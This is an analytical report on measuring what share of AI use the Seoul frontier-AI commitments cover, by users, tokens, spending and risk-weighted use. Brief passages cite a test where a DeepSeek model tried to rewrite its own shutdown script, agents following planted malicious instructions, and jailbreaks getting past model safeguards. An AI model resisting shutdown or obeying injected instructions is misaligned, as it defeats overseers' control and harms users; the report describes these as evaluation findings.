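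Including AI inside other products lowers the bottom of the coverage range from 64% to 51% and barely raises the top. The minimum for signatories stays at 1.2 billion users because all the added users might already use ChatGPT, while the Chinese total can grow a lot. At the bottom of the range, signatories have only 43 million more users than non-signatories, so a modest number of additional DeepSeek users abroad would bring coverage below half. Signatories very probably have most users, but the published numbers don't prove it under this broader definition.

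The broader definitions also move further from the Seoul text, since many of these features probably run on models well below the frontier.

### What a head count leaves out

A count of users gives a person who asks one question a week the same weight as a developer who runs AI agents all day. This can distort comparisons between apps, because people use some apps much more often than others. In September 2026, the average Doubao user opened the app 72.0 times and the average DeepSeek user 65.9 times, compared with 38.7 for Yuanbao, 26.2 for Kimi and fewer than 20 for Qwen, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

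Qwen has more users than DeepSeek but fewer total uses. DeepSeek has about 8.6 billion uses a month and Qwen has less than 3.4 billion, by our calculation, which multiplies user numbers from the first half of the year by September's uses per user. Doubao has 2.3 times as many users as Qwen and more than eight times as many uses.

A service can also gain users while losing its share of activity. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to more than 1 billion in August. But between January and June, its share of the prompts that Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70% to 50%, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo reports these estimates from the measurement company Comscore and notes that Comscore didn't disclose the size of its panels. OpenAI and Google have both signed, so this shift leaves coverage unchanged, but a similar shift towards DeepSeek would reduce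 it.

The amount of use per user also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. The analysis covers only individual plans, so it excludes business accounts, where some of the heaviest use may occur.

Business use is especially important for Anthropic, which gets 80% of its business from companies, according to EMARKETER. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the average non-coding user on Claude's enterprise plan costs an employer less than $75 a month, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. A count of people who open Claude captures little of what those large customers do with it.

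User counts leave out automated use. A program that sorts a bank's documents overnight may process more text than thousands of people do, but it adds no users to the count. A developer's user count can also leave out people who use its models through other companies' apps. More than 9 million developers build with Google's models each month, and the people who use the resulting apps aren't included in the Gemini app's 1 billion users. The same is true of non-signatories. In the Chinese city of Wuhu, a local platform gives companies access to Qwen and DeepSeek, and a customer who talks to one of those companies' chatbots may never open either app.

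## Measuring coverage by inference tokens

Coverage by inference tokens is the signatories' share of the tokens that AI models process when they answer requests. Unlike a count of users, it gives heavy users more weight than light ones and includes automated work. Pichai said in July 2026 that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the previous year.

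Inference tokens are a good denominator for harms that grow with the amount of activity, such as spam or automated attempts to break into computers. Like user counts, they work less well for the severe risks that the Seoul Commitments address.

### What a token count includes

Input tokens are everything a request sends to the model, including instructions, documents and the earlier conversation. Output tokens are what the model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where users can't see it, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) counts that reasoning as output. In its data on developers' requests, the average request in late 2025 had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens. Input was about 94% of the total (own calculation), so a count of all tokens mostly measures how much models read.

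Much of the input that AI agents send to models is repeated, because an agent works through a task in steps and usually resends the whole history at each one. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 more. After 20 steps, the model has received 390,000 input tokens, but only 29,000 of them were new (own calculation with invented numbers).

Providers can store the results of processing repeated text so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and they charge much less for this cached input. Tencent's Hy4 flash costs 0.5 yuan per million tokens of fresh input, 0.02 yuan for cached input and 2 yuan for output, according to 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍*. At those prices, caching would cut the cost of the agent's input by almost 90% (own calculation). For the same work, a token total that includes cached input would be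 13 times as large as one that leaves it out.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250, the document adds 25% more to the second developer's total. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) warns that a higher token total doesn't by itself mean that people prefer a model, both because of this difference and because some models write longer answers.

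The computation per token also depends on the model's size. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Hy4 flash has 224 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token, so it does about 34 times as much computation per token (own calculation).

### Published totals

Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its consumer and developer products in May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In July, Pichai said the company's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Those two rates equal about 32 and 23 trillion tokens a day, both less than a third of Google's total, so most of its tokens probably come from its own products.

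China's totals count use across the whole country. *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (Zhu, 2026) reported that the head of the National Data Administration put daily use at over 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 100 billion at the start of 2024. The official total for 2025 was about 21.1 quadrillion tokens, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). Google would process that many in less than seven months at its May 2026 rate (own calculation).

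Two institutes then published very different figures for June 2026. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) reported over 175 trillion tokens a day, according to 吴's *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) reported about 500 trillion, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026).

The table converts these totals to tokens per day and adds OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to models from many companies. OpenRouter's June total comes from 东方财富网's *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (2026).

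| What is counted | Published figure | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | May 2026 | 105 trillion |
| Google's model APIs | About 22 billion a minute | July 2026 | 32 trillion |
| China (National Data Administration) | Over 140 trillion a day | March 2026 | 140 trillion |
| China (CCID) | Over 175 trillion a day | June 2026 | 175 trillion |
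| China (CAICT) | About 500 trillion a day | June 2026 | 500 trillion |
| OpenRouter | 46.7 trillion a week | 15–21 June 2026 | 6.7 trillion |
| OpenRouter | 252 trillion a week | 23–29 November 2026 | 36 trillion |

*Conversions are own calculations.*

### Why China's two June figures differ

The cause of the difference is unclear, because neither institute's counting method appears in the press reports of the two figures. CCID, like CAICT, belongs to the industry ministry, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026), so the difference isn't a dispute between rival ministries. The higher figure also isn't an error confined to one article. 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* and TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported it in August, and 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated it in September.

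CCID's 175 trillion continues the trend in the National Data Administration's figures, which were 100 trillion in December and 140 trillion in March. CAICT's 500 trillion was nearly four times its own December level, which must therefore have been a little over 125 trillion. So the two series were fairly close in December, but by June CAICT's figure was almost three times CCID's (own calculation). If CAICT simply included a few more companies, the gap would probably have been large from the start.

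A better explanation would be something that grew very quickly in early 2026 and that only CAICT counted in full. It could plausibly be the context that agents read repeatedly, which TechNode names as a cause of rising demand, though this is a guess. CCID's "over 175 trillion" could also be a loose minimum, in which case the two figures don't strictly contradict each other.

China's computing capacity doesn't rule out the higher figure. The country had 2.45 million petaFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of July, according to 央视财经's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). One petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 6% of that capacity with models that use 12 billion parameters per token, or 24% with models that use 50 billion (own calculation, assuming chips run at full speed and no caching).

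### Google's share of the Google and China total

Any comparison with China depends heavily on which June figure is used. Google's 105 trillion tokens a day are 38% of the combined total for Google and China if China processed 175 trillion, but 17% if it processed 500 trillion (own calculation, data from May and June 2026).

The sum behind both percentages leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and every other signatory outside China, so neither percentage measures coverage. If all Chinese use belonged to non-signatories, the omitted signatories would need to process 70 trillion tokens a day, two-thirds of Google's total, to bring coverage to 50% under the lower Chinese figure. Under the higher figure, they would need 395 trillion, nearly four times Google's total (own calculations).

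A proper calculation would need totals for those companies from the same month and would have to avoid counting use of OpenAI's models on Azure twice. ByteDance's use within China should already be part of the national figure. The Chinese figures include an unknown amount of covered use from Zhipu and MiniMax.

### OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens

OpenRouter's data are much more useful for measuring coverage because they identify the model behind each request. OpenRouter credits tokens to the model's developer, whichever company hosts the model, and this attribution rule fits the Seoul text best.

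Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests. Most of their analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025. They worked from records of each request's model, time, token count and customer billing location, and couldn't read the requests themselves. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on an automatic classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of requests.

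On average, closed models from outside China processed 70% of each week's tokens, Chinese open-weight models 13.0%, and other open-weight models 13.7%. The Chinese open-weight share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Programming's share of tokens grew from about 11% in early 2025 to over 50% by the end of the period.

The study doesn't divide tokens by signatory, but its list of the ten largest open-weight developers allows a rough estimate of coverage. Their models processed 33.8 trillion tokens, led by DeepSeek (14.37 trillion) and Alibaba's Qwen (5.59 trillion). Six of the ten are Seoul signatories (Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, MiniMax, Zhipu and Google), and together they accounted for 35% of those tokens. If signatories had the same share of all open-weight use, and made nearly all the closed models from outside China, coverage was about 79% (own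 calculation).

OpenRouter's (2025) ranking of developers gives a similar result. xAI had 28.6% of tokens, Google 19.6%, Anthropic 13.2% and OpenAI 9.5%. These four signatories and MiniMax, which also signed, together had 74%. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had 11%, so coverage was between 74% and 89%, depending on how much of the remaining 15% belonged to signatories (own calculation).

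### The week of 23–29 November 2026

A year later, Chinese models were far ahead on the same platform. 宋 reported that, among the nine top-ranked models, the Chinese ones processed 165.94 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, 11.9 times the 13.94 trillion processed by the American ones. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, also counted the tenth model, which was American, and the ratio fell to 9.1.

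A developer's nationality doesn't reliably show whether it has signed, since some Chinese developers have signed and some American ones haven't. The table groups the same ten models by whether their developers have signed.

| Model | Developer | Tokens, 23–29 November 2026 | Signed Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 100 trillion | No |
| Hy4 flash | Tencent | 26.6 trillion | No |
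| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 13.5 trillion | No |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Zhipu | 12 trillion | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Luna | OpenAI | 7.39 trillion | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 6.55 trillion | Yes |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | About 4.7–5.1 trillion | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | About 4.4–4.7 trillion | No |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu | 4.37 trillion | Yes |
| Tenth model | An American developer | 4.33 trillion | Unknown |

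*The figures for MiniMax, Moonshot and the tenth model are own calculations, by subtraction from the published totals.*

The Seoul commitments covered 19% of the top ten models' tokens if the tenth model's developer hasn't signed, and about 22% if it has. The higher figure is probably right, because the tenth model was probably Nemotron 3 Ultra, which ranked ninth the week before and whose developer, Nvidia, has signed. American models had only 10% of the tokens, so counting only them as covered would miss about half of the covered use. The Joint Commitment covered 8–10%, because neither of the Chinese developers that signed the Seoul commitments has joined it (own calculations).

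The top ten accounted for 184 trillion of the platform's 252 trillion tokens. Since any developer's models could have processed the rest, coverage of the whole platform was between 14% and 43% (own calculation). Signatories can't have had a majority that week, because three models from DeepSeek and Tencent processed 56% of all tokens.

Counting the models below the top ten would probably raise coverage. In the week to 1 November, American models had 17% of the tokens on the short list of leading models in 东方财富网's *环比大增690％，MiniMax模型冲进全球AI大模型周Token调用榜第八！* (2026), and 25% on the top-20 list in DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*. Among the models that appeared only on the longer list, American ones had about half of the tokens. If signatories also had half of the tokens below the top ten in late November, coverage of the whole platform was a little under 30% (own calculation).

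Coverage on OpenRouter has also changed very quickly.

| Period | What is counted | Seoul coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All models | 74–89% |
| Week of 1 December 2025 | Top nine models | 100% |
| Week to 15 September 2026 | Top ten models | 41% |
| 23–29 November 2026 | Top ten models | 19–22% |
| 23–29 November 2026 | All models | 14–43% |

*Own calculations from OpenRouter's data.*

Coverage fell while the platform's weekly total grew about fortyfold, from 6.18 trillion to 252 trillion tokens, so the decline doesn't mean that signatories' models processed fewer tokens than a year earlier. Non-signatories gained most of the new use. One DeepSeek model processed 16 times as many tokens in late November 2026 as the entire platform had a year before.

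Most of these tokens probably fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI. 刘 notes that models from outside China held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with Kimi K3.1 Pro eleventh, 18 points behind the leader. If only those ten places count as frontier, none of the 165.94 trillion Chinese tokens belongs in the denominator, and coverage could be close to 100%.

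### Why OpenRouter is unrepresentative

Some reports treat OpenRouter as if it were the whole market. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) presents the 252 trillion tokens as "global AI model call volume" without mentioning OpenRouter. OpenRouter's daily token total in June 2026 was about 6% of Google's in May (own calculation).

OpenRouter's figures leave out requests that customers send directly to a developer, such as those from a bank with an Anthropic contract. They also leave out consumer apps such as ChatGPT and Doubao, cloud platforms and private installations. These omissions remove both covered and uncovered use, but probably more covered use, given how much of it goes through ChatGPT, Google's products and direct business contracts.

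The customers who appear in OpenRouter's data can switch models unusually easily. They can send each job to whichever model is cheapest for it, so inexpensive models attract bulk work. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the technology investor Tunguz (2026) found that open-weight models had 69.1% of OpenRouter's classified tokens in early June 2026, but thought they still accounted for only a fraction of all inference. Tunguz gives no figure for total inference.

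Free offers distort the ranking further. According to DoNews, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week and 6.23 trillion in the next, a drop of about 55%. That change alone lowered the Seoul commitments' coverage of OpenRouter by about four percentage points (own calculation). 东方财富网 reported a 690% increase for MiniMax in its headline for the same week, probably because OpenRouter ranks free and paid versions of a model separately. Dataconomy reports that free offers had also raised the token volume of an earlier MiniMax model.

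Developers sometimes test new models on OpenRouter under invented names and reveal themselves later. Of three such models in 2026, Ox Alpha came from Zhipu and Space Bunny Alpha from MiniMax, both signatories, while Owl Alpha came from Meituan, which hasn't signed. Until the developers came forward, the tokens from all three models belonged in the unknown quantity X.

A single customer can also affect OpenRouter's data. Aubakirova and colleagues traced a jump in the use of software tools in May 2025 largely to one big account. For these reasons, OpenRouter's data are good evidence of what price-conscious developers choose, but its coverage figures shouldn't be treated as coverage of all tokens.

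### Open-weight models that people run themselves

No platform records the tokens a model processes when someone runs it on their own computer. Aubakirova and colleagues note that many developers who use open-weight models for programming run them locally to avoid paying for an API. Companies may also run these models on their own servers to keep data private.

For models that people can download, download counts are the closest public substitute for token counts. Sundar Pichai said in July 2026 that people had downloaded Google's Gemma models more than 900 million times, including 300 million downloads of Gemma 4 since April. But a downloaded model may process billions of tokens or none, and automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. Gemma models are also small enough to run on personal devices, so they are unlikely to count as frontier AI.

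Some of this unseen use is covered, since Google has signed. But the most popular open-weight models on OpenRouter come from DeepSeek and Tencent, and private use may follow a similar pattern.

### Spending as an alternative

Coverage by spending is the signatories' share of what customers spend on AI. This measure reduces some of the problems with counting raw tokens, because cached input costs little and large models usually cost more than small ones.

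A model's share of usage can be very different when measured by tokens rather than by spending. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) compares OpenRouter's rankings by both. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 31% of the platform's tokens in the week of 16–22 November (own calculation), but received only 5.2% of the spending on coding, a category that accounts for 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 led that category with 22%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 6.4%.

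Those four models received less than half of the spending on writing code, so the data don't give a precise coverage figure. The result was clearer in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period and Google about 15%. That puts Seoul coverage at roughly 75% or more. Their figures exclude xAI, another signatory, because it gave its model away for a time.

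Average prices allow a rough estimate of Seoul coverage by spending in late November 2026. CAICT found an average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign models released in 2026, adjusted to make them comparable. At those prices, Seoul coverage among the top ten models is 44–56% of estimated spending, compared with 19–22% of tokens (own calculation). The true share of spending may be higher, since Hy4 flash and probably several other Chinese models on the list cost far less than the Chinese average.

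Spending is a reasonable measure of where businesses see value but a weak measure of how much people use AI. A price cut lowers a company's share of spending even if its customers use the model as much as before. Most users of free assistants pay nothing, and subscriptions cost the same however much people use them. Someone who runs an open-weight model pays for chips and electricity but pays nothing to its developer.

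### Inference compute as an alternative

Inference compute is the amount of calculation that models do to answer requests. A rough formula is:

inference compute = 2 × parameters used per token × tokens that are not cached

This measure corrects for differences in model size and for repeated input. Under the formula, Hy4 flash used about 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the last full week of November if none of its input was cached. Claude Opus 5.5 processed a quarter as many tokens, but it would have used more compute if it uses more than about 49 billion parameters per token (own calculations). Developers of closed models rarely publish that parameter count, and the cached share of each model's input is also usually unknown.

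Computing capacity can give a rough idea of the scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about half of its computing to inference in 2025, which implies about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of that year (own calculation). China's 2.45 million petaFLOPS would equal about 1.2 million H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit operations, or 2.5 million if it refers to 16-bit operations (own calculation), but this capacity is also used for training and covers all kinds of AI.

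CCID also found that the volume of data used for inference in China had exceeded the volume used for training for the first time. This does not necessarily mean that inference used more computing, because training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it.

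## Measuring coverage by risk-weighted use

Coverage by risk-weighted use is the signatories' share of AI use when more dangerous use counts for more. Each unit of use, such as a million tokens, gets a risk weight based on the harm it could cause. Use of a model that can plan a cyberattack then counts for more than the same number of tokens from a model that tidies up emails, whereas a plain token count treats them equally.

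coverage = sum of (use × risk weight) for signatories ÷ sum of (use × risk weight) for all developers

Only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles both sums and leaves coverage unchanged, but adding 5 to every weight changes it. A usable set of weights must therefore support claims such as "this use is five times as dangerous as that use". No organisation seems to have published such weights for the main AI models, so the calculations below use invented weights or test how much coverage depends on the weights chosen.

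### An invented example

Suppose a signatory has a frontier model and a small model, and a non-signatory has an open-weight model.

| Stream of use | Signed | Units of use | Risk weight | Weighted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory's frontier model | Yes | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Signatory's small model | Yes | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Non-signatory's open-weight model | No | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **370** |

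Coverage is 70% without weights and 68% (250 ÷ 370) with them (own calculations throughout this example). The two figures are close only because the high weight on the frontier model happens to offset the low weight on the small one.

Someone else might give the open-weight model a weight of 20, since anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. Its weighted use then rises to 600 and coverage drops to 29%, even though actual use hasn't changed. Informed people could disagree about whether 4 or 20 is the better weight.

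One benefit of weighting is that the kind of use the commitments leave out counts for less. This raises model-level coverage, which doesn't count the small model's 50 units as covered, from 20% to 54%.

It's also possible to ask how lopsided the weights would have to be to change the answer. If signatories have a share s of unweighted use, and their use is on average r times as risky as everyone else's, then:

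coverage = r × s ÷ (r × s + 1 − s)

Coverage is 50% when r = (1 − s) ÷ s, where s is signatories' share of use and r is the risk per unit of their use relative to non-signatories'. Signatories had about 20% of the top ten models' tokens on OpenRouter in late November 2026, so those tokens would need to be four times as risky as the others for coverage to reach half. Signatories' share of users was most plausibly 70–80%, so non-signatories' users would need to carry 2.3 to 4 times as much risk each for coverage to fall to half (own calculations). Readers can judge whether a fourfold difference is believable, though these calculations don't establish the actual weights.

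### Weights before and after safeguards

A risk weight can reflect either what a model could do with its safeguards off or what people can get from it with them on. The choice matters because signatories promised to reduce risk.

Suppose the signatory adds filters and monitoring to its frontier model, which lowers the model's weight from 10 to 2. The model's weighted use falls from 200 to 40. Coverage falls from 68% to 43%, even though the non-signatory's model is as dangerous as before and total weighted use went down. The table compares this with some other changes to the original case.

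| Change | Total weighted use | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 68% |
| Signatory's new safeguards cut its frontier model's weight from 10 to 2 | 210 | 43% |
| Signatory removes existing safeguards, and the weight rises from 10 to 30 | 770 | 84% |
| Non-signatory's new safeguards cut its model's weight from 4 to 1 | 280 | 89% |

If use is weighted by the risk that remains after safeguards, measured coverage falls when a signatory adds safeguards and rises when it takes fewer precautions. This makes the measure circular, because the commitments are supposed to reduce risk, and reducing it makes them appear to cover less. These weights also make coverage depend on whether companies keep their promises, which a measure based on signatures is meant to leave out.

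Weighting use by its risk before safeguards avoids the circularity. Coverage is then the share of potential danger that comes from companies that have promised to control it, and it stays at 68% when the signatory adds filters. Weighting use by the risk that remains after safeguards shows how that risk is divided between signatories and other companies. This could help a government decide which companies to talk to next, but a low figure might mean that signatories have reduced their risk, so the total remaining risk needs to appear beside the percentage.

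In practice, "before" and "after" are hard to separate. Developers train some safeguards into the model itself, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers and don't apply to downloaded copies of the model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

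One model can therefore need two weights, depending on how people access it. If 10 of the 30 uncovered units in the example went through the developer's filtered service at a weight of 1.2, and the other 20 came from downloaded copies at a weight of 4, coverage would be 73%. DeepSeek now makes this distinction in a policy published on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, it will test models with the external filters removed before publishing model weights, and a model approved for its hosted service won't automatically qualify for download.

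### Weights from capability tests

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer, so they are the natural source of risk weights before safeguards are taken into account. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, runs these tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Zhipu's open-weight model with leading American ones.

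One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, from crashing the program to taking it over. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for this test but left the trained-in ones active, so even their scores were measured with some safeguards in place.

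There is no obvious way to turn such scores into weights. Dividing one score by the other would rate Mythos Preview 2.7 times as dangerous as GLM-5.2. CAISI's statistical model uses the odds of success instead, and the odds implied by these two scores differ by a factor of 4.9 (own calculations).

Results for Kimi K3, from the non-signatory Moonshot, are even harder to convert into risk weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most cyber-capable models achieved the most serious kind of takeover on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. By that standard, its weight would be zero. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, which suggests a ratio of only 1.7 (own calculation). It also finished the whole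 attack in one of ten attempts, so a weight of zero is clearly wrong.

Capability tests have biases in both directions. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its results probably understate open-weight models slightly, because the testers didn't tune their set-up for each one. That would make uncovered use look safer than it is and coverage look too high. The simulated networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they probably exaggerate what any model could do to a well-protected company. A hacking score also doesn't show how much weight to give biological risks.

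### Weights from safeguard tests

Weighting use by the risk that remains after safeguards requires knowing how often a model goes along with harmful requests, which safeguard tests measure. In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST reported that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's model responded to 94% of malicious requests and the American models to 8%, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

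A risk weight should reflect capability as well as compliance rate, since a model that complies with every harmful request but can't do anything harmful poses no risk. A simple approach would multiply the two. In the invented example, applying a compliance rate of 8% to both of the signatory's models and 94% to the non-signatory's reduces coverage from 68% to 15% (own calculation). Signatories could therefore appear to cover most of the risk or very little of it, depending on whether the weights account for safeguards.

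The compliance rate also depends on how testers phrase the request, so GLM-5.2's rate for hacking could be close to zero or 100%, depending on the test. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious framing.

For open-weight models, these tests give only a lower bound on misuse, because a determined person can remove the refusals. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, so its results leave out any filters in the developers' hosted services. The results are a reasonable guide to the risk from people running private copies, but may overstate the risk from people using the developers' own apps.

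Companies also test each other's models. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, in 64–100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu, so an independent replication would be more convincing. Both companies have signed the Seoul Commitments, so risk weights that account for safeguards could vary as much among signatories as between signatories and non-signatories.

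In July 2025 CAICT, the think tank behind China's AI Safety Commitments, also rated models by risk, evaluating nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk and nine as medium risk. These tiers rank the models but don't show how many times riskier medium is than low. CAICT also anonymised most of its results. Of the three companies, only Zhipu is a signatory, so readers can't tell which of the anonymised ratings belong to covered models.

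### Weights from misuse reports and incident databases

Weights could instead be based on past harm. Some AI companies publish accounts of how criminals and governments have misused their models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two from Anthropic, one about criminals who handed much of their hacking to an AI agent and another about the first espionage campaign run largely by AI.

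Anthropic could write those reports because the attackers' requests passed through its systems. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor private copies, as UK AISI points out.

Companies that monitor misuse therefore report more of it, and weights based on their reports would make them look more dangerous. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory have equal use and 100 cases of misuse each. The signatory finds and publishes 80 of its cases, while only five of the non-signatory's cases become public, through the police or the press. The signatory's weight would be 16 times the non-signatory's, and measured coverage would be 94%, although the signatory's true share of the misuse is 50% (own calculation, invented numbers). If the signatory cut its investigations team and found and published only 40 cases, it would appear half as dangerous.

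A lack of reported attacks is hard to interpret for the same reason. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), says that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence for giving the model a low risk weight, because investigators may need months to work out which tools an attacker used, and may never find out.

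Incident databases collect cases from many sources, mostly news reports, so they depend less on each company's own monitoring and more on what journalists notice. A shocking answer from a famous chatbot will probably appear in several articles, while a quiet data theft using a little-known model may not appear in any. Incidents are also likely to be better reported in English than in other languages. If signatories have the better-known products, this bias again raises their weights and therefore measured coverage.

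Past incidents are least useful for weighting the harms that the Seoul Commitments address. If no biological attack using AI has happened, a method based on past incidents gives every model a biological risk weight of zero.

### Weights from quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model estimates harm that hasn't happened yet. The most detailed attempt for AI and hacking comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack, each with the same basic structure:

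expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In the model, the probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of an attack's necessary steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious software there. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

The researchers first estimate these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. Because the numbers are multiplied together, small increases in each can greatly increase the expected harm. For example, if AI increases the number of attackers from 100 to 120, yearly attempts per attacker from 10 to 12, the chance of success from 5% to 8% and the damage per successful attack from $100,000 to $110,000,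 expected yearly harm rises from $5 million to $12.7 million, about 2.5 times as much (own calculation, invented numbers).

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates with ranges, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the general method. But one ransomware scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert, so the human panel did only that one. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its numbers for implausible values.

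In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased expected harm. The size of the increase is much less certain. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues had estimates from both human and simulated experts, and the increase estimated by the humans could be more than ten times larger. One human expert gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. If the open-weight model's weight in the invented example were uncertain by a factor of ten, its true value could be 40 instead of 4, which would reduce coverage from 68% to 17% (own calculation).

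Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so risk weights based on them would not account for safeguards. They also measure harm in money, which captures the harm from ransomware better than the harm from disrupting a hospital.

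Risk models are also an awkward source of risk weights, because they estimate the yearly harm from attackers who have a certain AI, while a risk weight is harm per unit of use. Dividing an AI model's yearly harm by its tokens gives a weight, but multiplying that weight by the same tokens just returns the yearly harm. With perfect risk models, coverage would be the signatories' share of expected harm, and nobody would need to count use. Counting use only matters when the weights are rough, for example when one weight has to serve for a whole class of models.

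### The precedent of bank capital rules

Banks have used risk weights since the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced them in 1988. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital so it can absorb losses if borrowers don't repay. The rules require more capital for riskier loans.

Under the original rules, most loans to companies had a weight of 100%, home mortgages 50% and loans to the governments of rich countries 0%. A bank with $100 million of each would have assets of $300 million but risk-weighted assets of $150 million. It would need capital of at least 8% of the weighted figure, or $12 million (own calculation).

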